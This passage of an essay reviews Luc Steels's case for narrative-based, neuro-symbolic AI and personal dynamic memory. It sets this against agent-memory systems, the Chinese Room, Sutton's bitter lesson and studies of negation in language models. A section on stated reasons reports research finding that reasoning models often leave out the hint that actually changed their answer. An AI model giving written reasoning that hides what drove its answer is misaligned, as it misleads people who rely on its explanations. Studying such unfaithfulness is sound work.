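Xu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MEM*, had a language model write a note about each new piece of a conversation, with keywords, tags and a short description of the context. The system uses embeddings to find similar older notes, and the model decides which of them to link. It may then rewrite the descriptions and tags of the older notes to reflect the new one. This rewriting is very close to what Steels means by dynamic. Xu and colleagues tested the system on questions about long conversations held over many sessions. On questions that required combining information from several sessions, the full system with GPT-4o-mini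 scored 27 out of 100 on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. The score fell to 21 when they turned off the rewriting of old notes, and to about 10 when they removed the links as well. The scores are low, but the differences suggest that revising old memories is worthwhile.

In *Hindsight is 20/20*, Latimer, Boschi and colleagues (2025) divided an agent's memory into facts about the world, the agent's own experiences, summaries of people and things, and beliefs that can change. They tested it on LongMemEval, a set of 500 questions about long chat histories. A fairly small open model answered 39% correctly when given the whole history at once and 83.6% with the structured memory. With a larger model, the system reached 91.4%. These results support Steels's suspicion that more stored material can make retrieval worse, although a long history probably affects stronger models less.

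Together, these systems perform most of the operations on Steels's list. They store interpretations, find relevant ones, use them to fill gaps and link new entries to old, and A-MEM also revises what it has stored. Forgetting is less developed, and A-MEM has no procedure for it. But *Mi-Memory* (2026), a report on a memory framework for personal AI that runs across phones, cars and homes, includes correction and forgetting among its requirements for such a memory.

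The tests mostly measure whether a system can recall and combine what someone told it, which is only part of what Steels wanted. He also wanted past narratives to change how a system understands something new, as when a driver who once saw a distracted parent step into traffic interprets the next pedestrian's behavior differently. A system could do very well on LongMemEval and still be poor at that. But given these results, it is hard to conclude that a working personal memory requires hand-built frames.

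### Do people need narratives at all?

Steels writes that cognitive scientists have long accepted narratives as an essential ingredient of human intelligence. The best-known dissenter is the philosopher Galen Strawson. In "Against Narrativity" (2004), he argues against the claims that people experience their lives as a story and that they ought to. He argues that some people are "Episodic", meaning that they know they have a past but don't feel that their present self was there in it. Strawson counts himself among them and thinks such a life can go very well.

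Most of this doesn't apply to Steels. His claim is about making sense of particular experiences, such as an empty chair in a restaurant, and an Episodic person can do that as well as anyone. Steels wants an agent to link its narratives in memory, but he doesn't require them to form a life story.

Strawson also makes a point that is harder to answer. He says that if making coffee counts as a narrative because it requires thinking ahead and doing things in the right order, then the claim that people live by narratives is trivial. Baking almond cookies is much like making coffee. If a narrative is any connected account of events and their causes, hardly anyone will deny that understanding a recipe requires one, but the word adds little to "plan" or "model". The word is more useful for motives and perspectives, where two people can tell different stories about the same facts, but MUHAI's cooking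 programs demonstrate little in that area.

### Keeping the memory with its user

A memory of this kind would be extremely private because it would contain what someone did at home and the system's theories about why. According to CORDIS, the MUHAI project will store each memory locally with the user, who owns the data, so that there is no central database for thieves to break into. CORDIS doesn't report that this has been done.

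The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *The Future of Personal AI* (2026) makes a related case based on competition and control. It argues that as AI reasoning becomes abundant, knowledge of the individual user will be the scarce resource, and that companies could lock this knowledge into their own products. It proposes instead a memory that the user controls, can move between tools, and can share selectively.

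Local storage is a good default, but it only partly protects privacy. If the assistant sends pieces of the memory to a model on a company's servers for interpretation, those pieces still leave the house. The memory will also contain narratives about guests and relatives who never agreed to be in it. It is also unclear whose memory it is. Steels's original idea was that the agent has its own past, while MUHAI's privacy plan assumes that the past belongs to the user, and these are very different for a robot that has worked in ten households.

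Deletion is even harder because the memory is dynamic. By the time a user asks the assistant to forget an illness, that episode may have changed how the assistant explains many others, such as a cancelled holiday or a new diet. Erasing the original entry would leave those explanations in place, and anyone who read them could infer the illness.

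## Why Steels wants neural networks combined with symbolic knowledge

The best results with agent memory so far come from language models, which are neural networks and which Steels considers unable to handle meaning. He thinks they need symbolic knowledge alongside them. His argument from 2020 has four steps:

1. Numerical systems represent the contexts in which words occur, which is only an indirect substitute for what the words mean.
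2. Symbolic systems get closer to meaning, but their symbols have no systematic connection to the world, and nobody can write down every exception to their rules.
3. Each approach has what the other lacks. Numerical methods start from sensor readings and tolerate approximate matches, while symbolic reasoning is precise and can combine known parts into new wholes.
4. Even a combination isn't enough without narratives and a memory of earlier ones.

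Steels traces the practice of ignoring meaning to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who deliberately left it out. Steels sees the appeal, because training data almost never comes with its meaning written out, so a method that ignores meaning can learn from far more data. But he also blames ignoring meaning for nonsensical translations and for image labelling that fails after tiny changes to a picture.

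Steels's description of neural translation was already dated. He describes it as matching short runs of words in one language with short runs in another, which fits the older statistical systems better than the neural ones that had replaced them. The first step of his argument also leaves a gap. Even if contexts are an indirect substitute for meaning, enough of them could make a very good one, and only experiments can settle how good. The third step doesn't follow automatically either, since even a flawless symbolic planner will make bad cookies if a camera mistakes salt for sugar.

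### The Chinese Room

Steels supports the second step with Searle's Chinese Room. In *Minds, brains, and programs*, Searle (1980) directed this argument at Schank's restaurant programs. In one of Searle's examples, a man orders a hamburger, gets one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. People asked whether he ate the hamburger say no, although the story doesn't include that detail. Schank's program could give the same kind of answer by using its restaurant script, and some researchers concluded that it literally understood the story.

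Searle imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols in one batch with those in another. Unknown to him, the people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions. With good enough rules, his replies look like a native speaker's, yet he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. A computer following such rules has nothing more than he has, so Searle concluded that it doesn't understand the story either.

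This is awkward for Steels, who took the idea of a dynamic memory from Schank. Steels reads the Chinese Room argument as an objection to symbols that have no contact with the world, and he suggests sensors as part of the solution. Searle had already rejected that solution. He argued that even if some of the symbols came from a robot's camera and others moved its legs, the man in the room would still only be matching shapes and wouldn't know that there was a robot. If Searle is right, a hybrid system understands no more than a symbolic one.

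Steels can probably accept this, because he defines understanding by what a system does with an experience. But then he can't use Searle's argument against language models either. The argument is still contested. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports 27 replies in the issue that first published it, and well over 100 articles on it by the mid-1990s.

### Fast associations and rich models

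In the opening chapter of Blin and colleagues, Steels restated the case in terms of two kinds of intelligence, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Reactive intelligence is fast and relies on learned associations between stimulus and response. Deliberative intelligence is slow and involves building a rich model of the situation and considering several hypotheses, and the reasons behind its conclusions can be put into words.

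Steels illustrates the difference with two unfinished sentences. In one, Frank cannot come because his wife has "tested positive for ...". Most readers in 2022 would have added "covid" without thinking, since they had seen the phrase so often. In the other, Lise has just married and is even happier because she "tested positive for ...". Here "pregnancy" fits better, although "covid" was the more frequent ending. He thinks choosing the better ending requires knowledge of marriage, children and what makes people happy.

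The example doesn't show this. The frequency of a four-word phrase is the wrong statistic, and a network that processes the whole sentence can also use "marriage" and "happy". His follow-up questions are harder. He asks whether Frank still has to miss the meeting if it is in Australia and he has spent the past month there while his wife stayed in the Netherlands. Answering requires some grasp of why her test mattered.

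The two kinds of intelligence don't line up neatly with numerical and symbolic AI. Steels himself counts most early expert systems as reactive, though they were symbolic, because they matched patterns and jumped to solutions. Conversely, today's language models can write out intermediate steps, try alternatives and spend longer on hard problems without a separate symbolic component. In the cooking tests described earlier, for example, the models planned much better once they had to predict the effect of each action. Steels was right that quick association isn't enough, but slow reasoning doesn't seem to need hand-written symbols.

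### A shared workspace

Steels's proposed design goes back to the "blackboard" systems of early AI. Different programs, which he calls knowledge sources, read from and write to one shared data structure. When the task is understanding, that structure is the unfinished narrative. The knowledge sources include vision, language, general facts, mental simulation and memory of past episodes, and any of them can contribute at any time.

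One of his recipes, for linguine with lentils, shows why this might help. It includes the instruction "put the lid on the pan", but no lid appears in the earlier steps. The language component could post a question about which lid this is. The ontology could add that pans have lids, and the discourse model that a pan appeared earlier. If the camera then finds no lid on the counter, the system can look for a pan lid in the cupboard. This is the sort of cooperation Steels wants, though he doesn't trace the example through the workspace himself.

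An attention mechanism directs the system's effort using measures of progress, such as how much ambiguity remains, how well the fragments of the narrative connect, and how far the narrative is from closure. These measures can also get worse if a new fact contradicts what the system had pieced together.

A meta-level above the workspace catches errors before they make the whole system fail, controls learning (including how narratives enter memory), and contains a value system that checks decisions against human values. Steels lists these as requirements for future work and doesn't explain how the value system would evaluate decisions.

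### Values and VALAWAI

That became the subject of VALAWAI (Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence), another EU-funded project, for which Steels wrote the proposal. VALAWAI's *Neural Models* describes a design with three layers. The first contains separate modules for jobs such as recognising faces or detecting emotions. The second is a global workspace, where the modules' outputs compete until one coherent picture of the situation wins. The third is a reflective layer that monitors the workspace, reasons about values and feeds its conclusions back. The global workspace comes from a theory of consciousness by the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux, who built on a psychological theory inspired by blackboard systems, an earlier AI design.

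Steels (2024), in *Values, Norms and AI*, distinguishes being aware of a norm from following it. A pedestrian in a hurry may know that the light is red and cross anyway. Similarly, a value-aware system represents norms or values explicitly but may still violate them. This explicit representation partly answers the con-artist problem raised earlier, since Steels no longer relies on understanding alone to produce good behaviour.

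Explicit values do allow better explanations. If a social media platform blocks a user, a value-aware system could name the rule the user broke and the reason for it. Steels writes that a model like ChatGPT absorbs values implicitly from its training data, and that developers can influence those values only by choosing the data. His account omits the later training on human feedback, which developers were already using to shape how such models behave.

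He also worries that his own remedy, value-aware AI, might increase technocratic control by giving machines fixed, formal values, whereas laws are deliberately a little vague so that courts can adapt them. Until researchers know how to keep that flexibility and protect privacy, he writes, "we should refrain from too hastily introducing value-aware AI in real world settings".

The project has nonetheless worked on medical decisions, social robots and social media. CORDIS's *Value-Aware Artificial Intelligence*, which covers the period up to March 2025, mostly lists designs, measures and early work with users. It also reports that the moral values people express help to separate the camps in online debates about immigration. According to DeepSync's *Conscious Machines?*, an interview from around the time of the 2025 Venice Biennale, hospitals are already using prototypes, but the article gives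 no results. Steels's opinion of generative AI had hardly changed. He called it "amazing" but "a prediction machine" that doesn't understand what its output is about.

### Two objections and the bitter lesson

One of the two objections Steels answers in the 2022 chapter is that statistics and enough data will suffice for most uses that matter. He replies that systems built this way are fragile, that their outputs are hard to explain, and that they handle new situations badly. This was a reasonable reply in 2022, but it holds only if these faults persist.

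The second objection is that deliberative AI would be useful but is impossible, because machines can't acquire the knowledge it needs. Earlier attempts had stalled on this problem. In reply, Steels points to large knowledge graphs, better grammars and advances in computer vision. Yet his colleagues still had to write the grammar and frames for one cookie recipe by hand. The best reply now comes from the technology he was criticising, because language models have since become a far easier source of everyday knowledge.

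A year before Steels's position paper, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards), attacked the use of hand-built knowledge in AI. Sutton (2019) argues in *The Bitter Lesson* that researchers keep building their own knowledge into AI because it helps at first and feels satisfying, but that progress then levels off and a more general method that uses more computing power wins. This happened in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He calls the methods that lost "human-centric", meaning that they copy how people believe they think.

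The speech example is particularly uncomfortable for Steels. He cites HEARSAY, a 1970s speech system, as a remarkable early demonstration of language understanding. But HEARSAY, which was also the best-known early blackboard system, belonged to the knowledge-heavy tradition that lost to statistical methods.

Go is a more ambiguous case, because Steels and Sutton both cite it in support of their views. Steels presents AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players, as reactive and deliberative intelligence working together, while Sutton credits search and learning. Both descriptions fit, since AlphaGo used neural networks to guide a search through possible moves. So the bitter lesson applies to some hybrids more than others. It counts against frames for bowls and butter, but much less against a general procedure such as search, which works with whatever knowledge the system has learned.

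Sutton, too, has reservations about language models. *Experience beats knowledge* (NUS News, 2025) reports his view that truly intelligent AI would need data from experience rather than a static stock of data. Steels's robots, which invented words while trying to communicate, were an early attempt at something similar.

### Robins and empty chairs

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, completed both "A robin is a ..." and "A robin is not a ..." with "bird". Steels wrote that such failures would not improve "with more data or with a better induction algorithm", because they came from the limits of learning from examples. Later research can test this prediction directly.

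The prediction as stated was wrong, even for BERT. *Making Language Models Robust Against Negation* (2025) reports that further training on tasks designed around negation improved BERT and a related model on nine benchmarks. The training was self-supervised, so it needed no hand-labeled data.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Truong and colleagues in which larger models were no better at noticing a negation, and sometimes worse, until they were trained to follow instructions. In the 2026 paper's own tests, models' accuracy changed greatly depending on whether a sentence used a negative prefix or the word "not", even though the meaning was the same.

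The problem persists, and the errors can be serious. In another 2026 study covered by the same review, Elkins and Chun found that open-source models endorsed prohibited actions 77% of the time under a simple negation.

Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied why this happens in *How Language Models Process Negation*. They found that open-weight models which answer wrongly often contain components that process the negation correctly, but other components in later layers push the model towards a simple shortcut. Accuracy rose greatly when the researchers switched those later components off. In two small models, they also found that the network builds a representation of the whole negative phrase, so that "not gas" promotes liquids and solids. The failure looks more like a fault in a learned mechanism than a limit on what a network can learn.

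Steels's picture example is also dated. In 2020, he contrasted a human viewer, who works out that the mother has left the restaurant table, with software that drew boxes around the people. Language models that accept pictures can now answer questions of this kind, although the poster is no longer a good test because Steels published it with the answers. Absence remained difficult for some systems, though. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (2025), by Alhamoud and colleagues, tested models that match pictures with captions and found that they often did no better than chance when a caption mentioned what was missing. Training on millions of extra captions with negations helped considerably, so more data again improved something Steels had said it couldn't.

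VALAWAI's social robot uses a language model to combine camera input with the conversation, although the paper that CORDIS describes covers only six interactions.

### Stated reasons and real ones

Steels's complaint about explanations has held up better. He dismissed the methods of 2022, such as highlighting the part of an image that influenced a decision, as a stopgap. He wanted systems to set out the background knowledge and reasoning steps in terms people use. Language models now write explanations of this kind, but they may not describe how the model reached its answer.

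A team at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They added hints to questions and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. Both models are now old, and people are also bad at reporting what influenced them. Still, a judge who reads such an explanation could easily miss the real reason for a recommendation.

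Researchers can also look inside the network, as Zhou and colleagues did to explain how two small models handle negation. But negation is one narrow ability, and a judge would need to know how a much larger system had reached its conclusion about a whole case.

A symbolic system has an advantage here. In the postcard example from the previous section, an agent displays the same chain of rules that produced its answer.

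### Does a model with a proof checker count as a hybrid?

A language model can write a mathematical proof in a formal language and pass it to a proof checker, a symbolic program that accepts the proof only if every step follows from the rules. It can also write code and run it. If AlphaGo combines reactive and deliberative intelligence, a language model using these tools surely does too.

Steels points out that an equation solver can't start until somebody has turned a word problem into equations, and that this step is the one that takes understanding. In a model with a proof checker, the neural network does this step, though one might expect otherwise from Steels's work. The checker verifies the logic, but not whether the formal statement matches the question someone wanted answered.

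That translation is easier in fields like mathematics, which already have precise definitions. Cooking lacks them, and the language model that had to translate cooking tasks for a planning program failed on every one. A language model with a proof checker meets Steels's minimum requirement for a hybrid, but it lacks the narratives and personal memory he also requires. This combination also suggests that the symbolic part can be small and general, with most of the knowledge in the neural part.

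### Whether any of this is understanding

Not everyone accepts good performance as proof of understanding. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues (2026) describe two programs that predict how far an object falls. One looks up past measurements in a table and gets 83% right. The other applies Newton's formula, ignores air resistance and gets 76% right. Someone who equates understanding with test results will say the first program understands falling better, while someone who cares about the model inside will choose the second. The second also has an advantage on new cases, because the first has no answer for a time that isn't in its table.

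Steels mostly belongs with those who judge understanding by what is inside a system, since he defines understanding as building a rich model. Neural networks may build such models without anyone designing them. Chen and colleagues cite a language model that learned only from sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, yet seems to have recovered the state of the board and the rules. They also cite a system trained on taxi routes that predicted routes well, although its implied map contained impossible streets. Good predictions are therefore weak evidence of a good model, but a system trained on prediction may still have some model.

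Stevan Harnad, the cognitive scientist who named the symbol grounding problem, thinks a better internal model wouldn't help. In a dialogue with GPT-4 in *Language writ large* (Harnad, 2025), he argues that a language model is like a dictionary. A dictionary's definitions lead only to other words, and readers understand them because they have seen and handled some of the things the words refer to. The model's words are "parasitic" on the experience of the people who wrote its training data. Harnad admits nobody can fully explain why the model performs so well without any grounding of its own.

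Harnad is more hopeful than Searle about robots. He argues that Searle could carry out a chatbot's program himself but couldn't become a robot by following instructions, because sensing and moving aren't just computation. This argument supports Steels's demand for contact with the world, but it doesn't support using frames or rules.

The reply is that other people's experience may be enough. Nobody alive has met Napoleon, but people can refer to him because a chain of speakers and writers leads back to him. Chen and colleagues describe the view that language models connect to the world in the same way, through the people who wrote their training texts. Critics answer that a model also needs senses, or an intention to communicate. The Napoleon example works better for names than for a word like "hot", which most people learned by touching something.

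History also matters to Steels because he wants each agent's memory to come from its own past. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another woman named Alex is so similar that sessions with her would have left the system in exactly the same state. Does the system understand her too, although they have never met? The same question would arise if an engineer copied a robot's Personal Dynamic Memory into a new robot, which would then interpret every kitchen using the first robot's memories of burning cookies.
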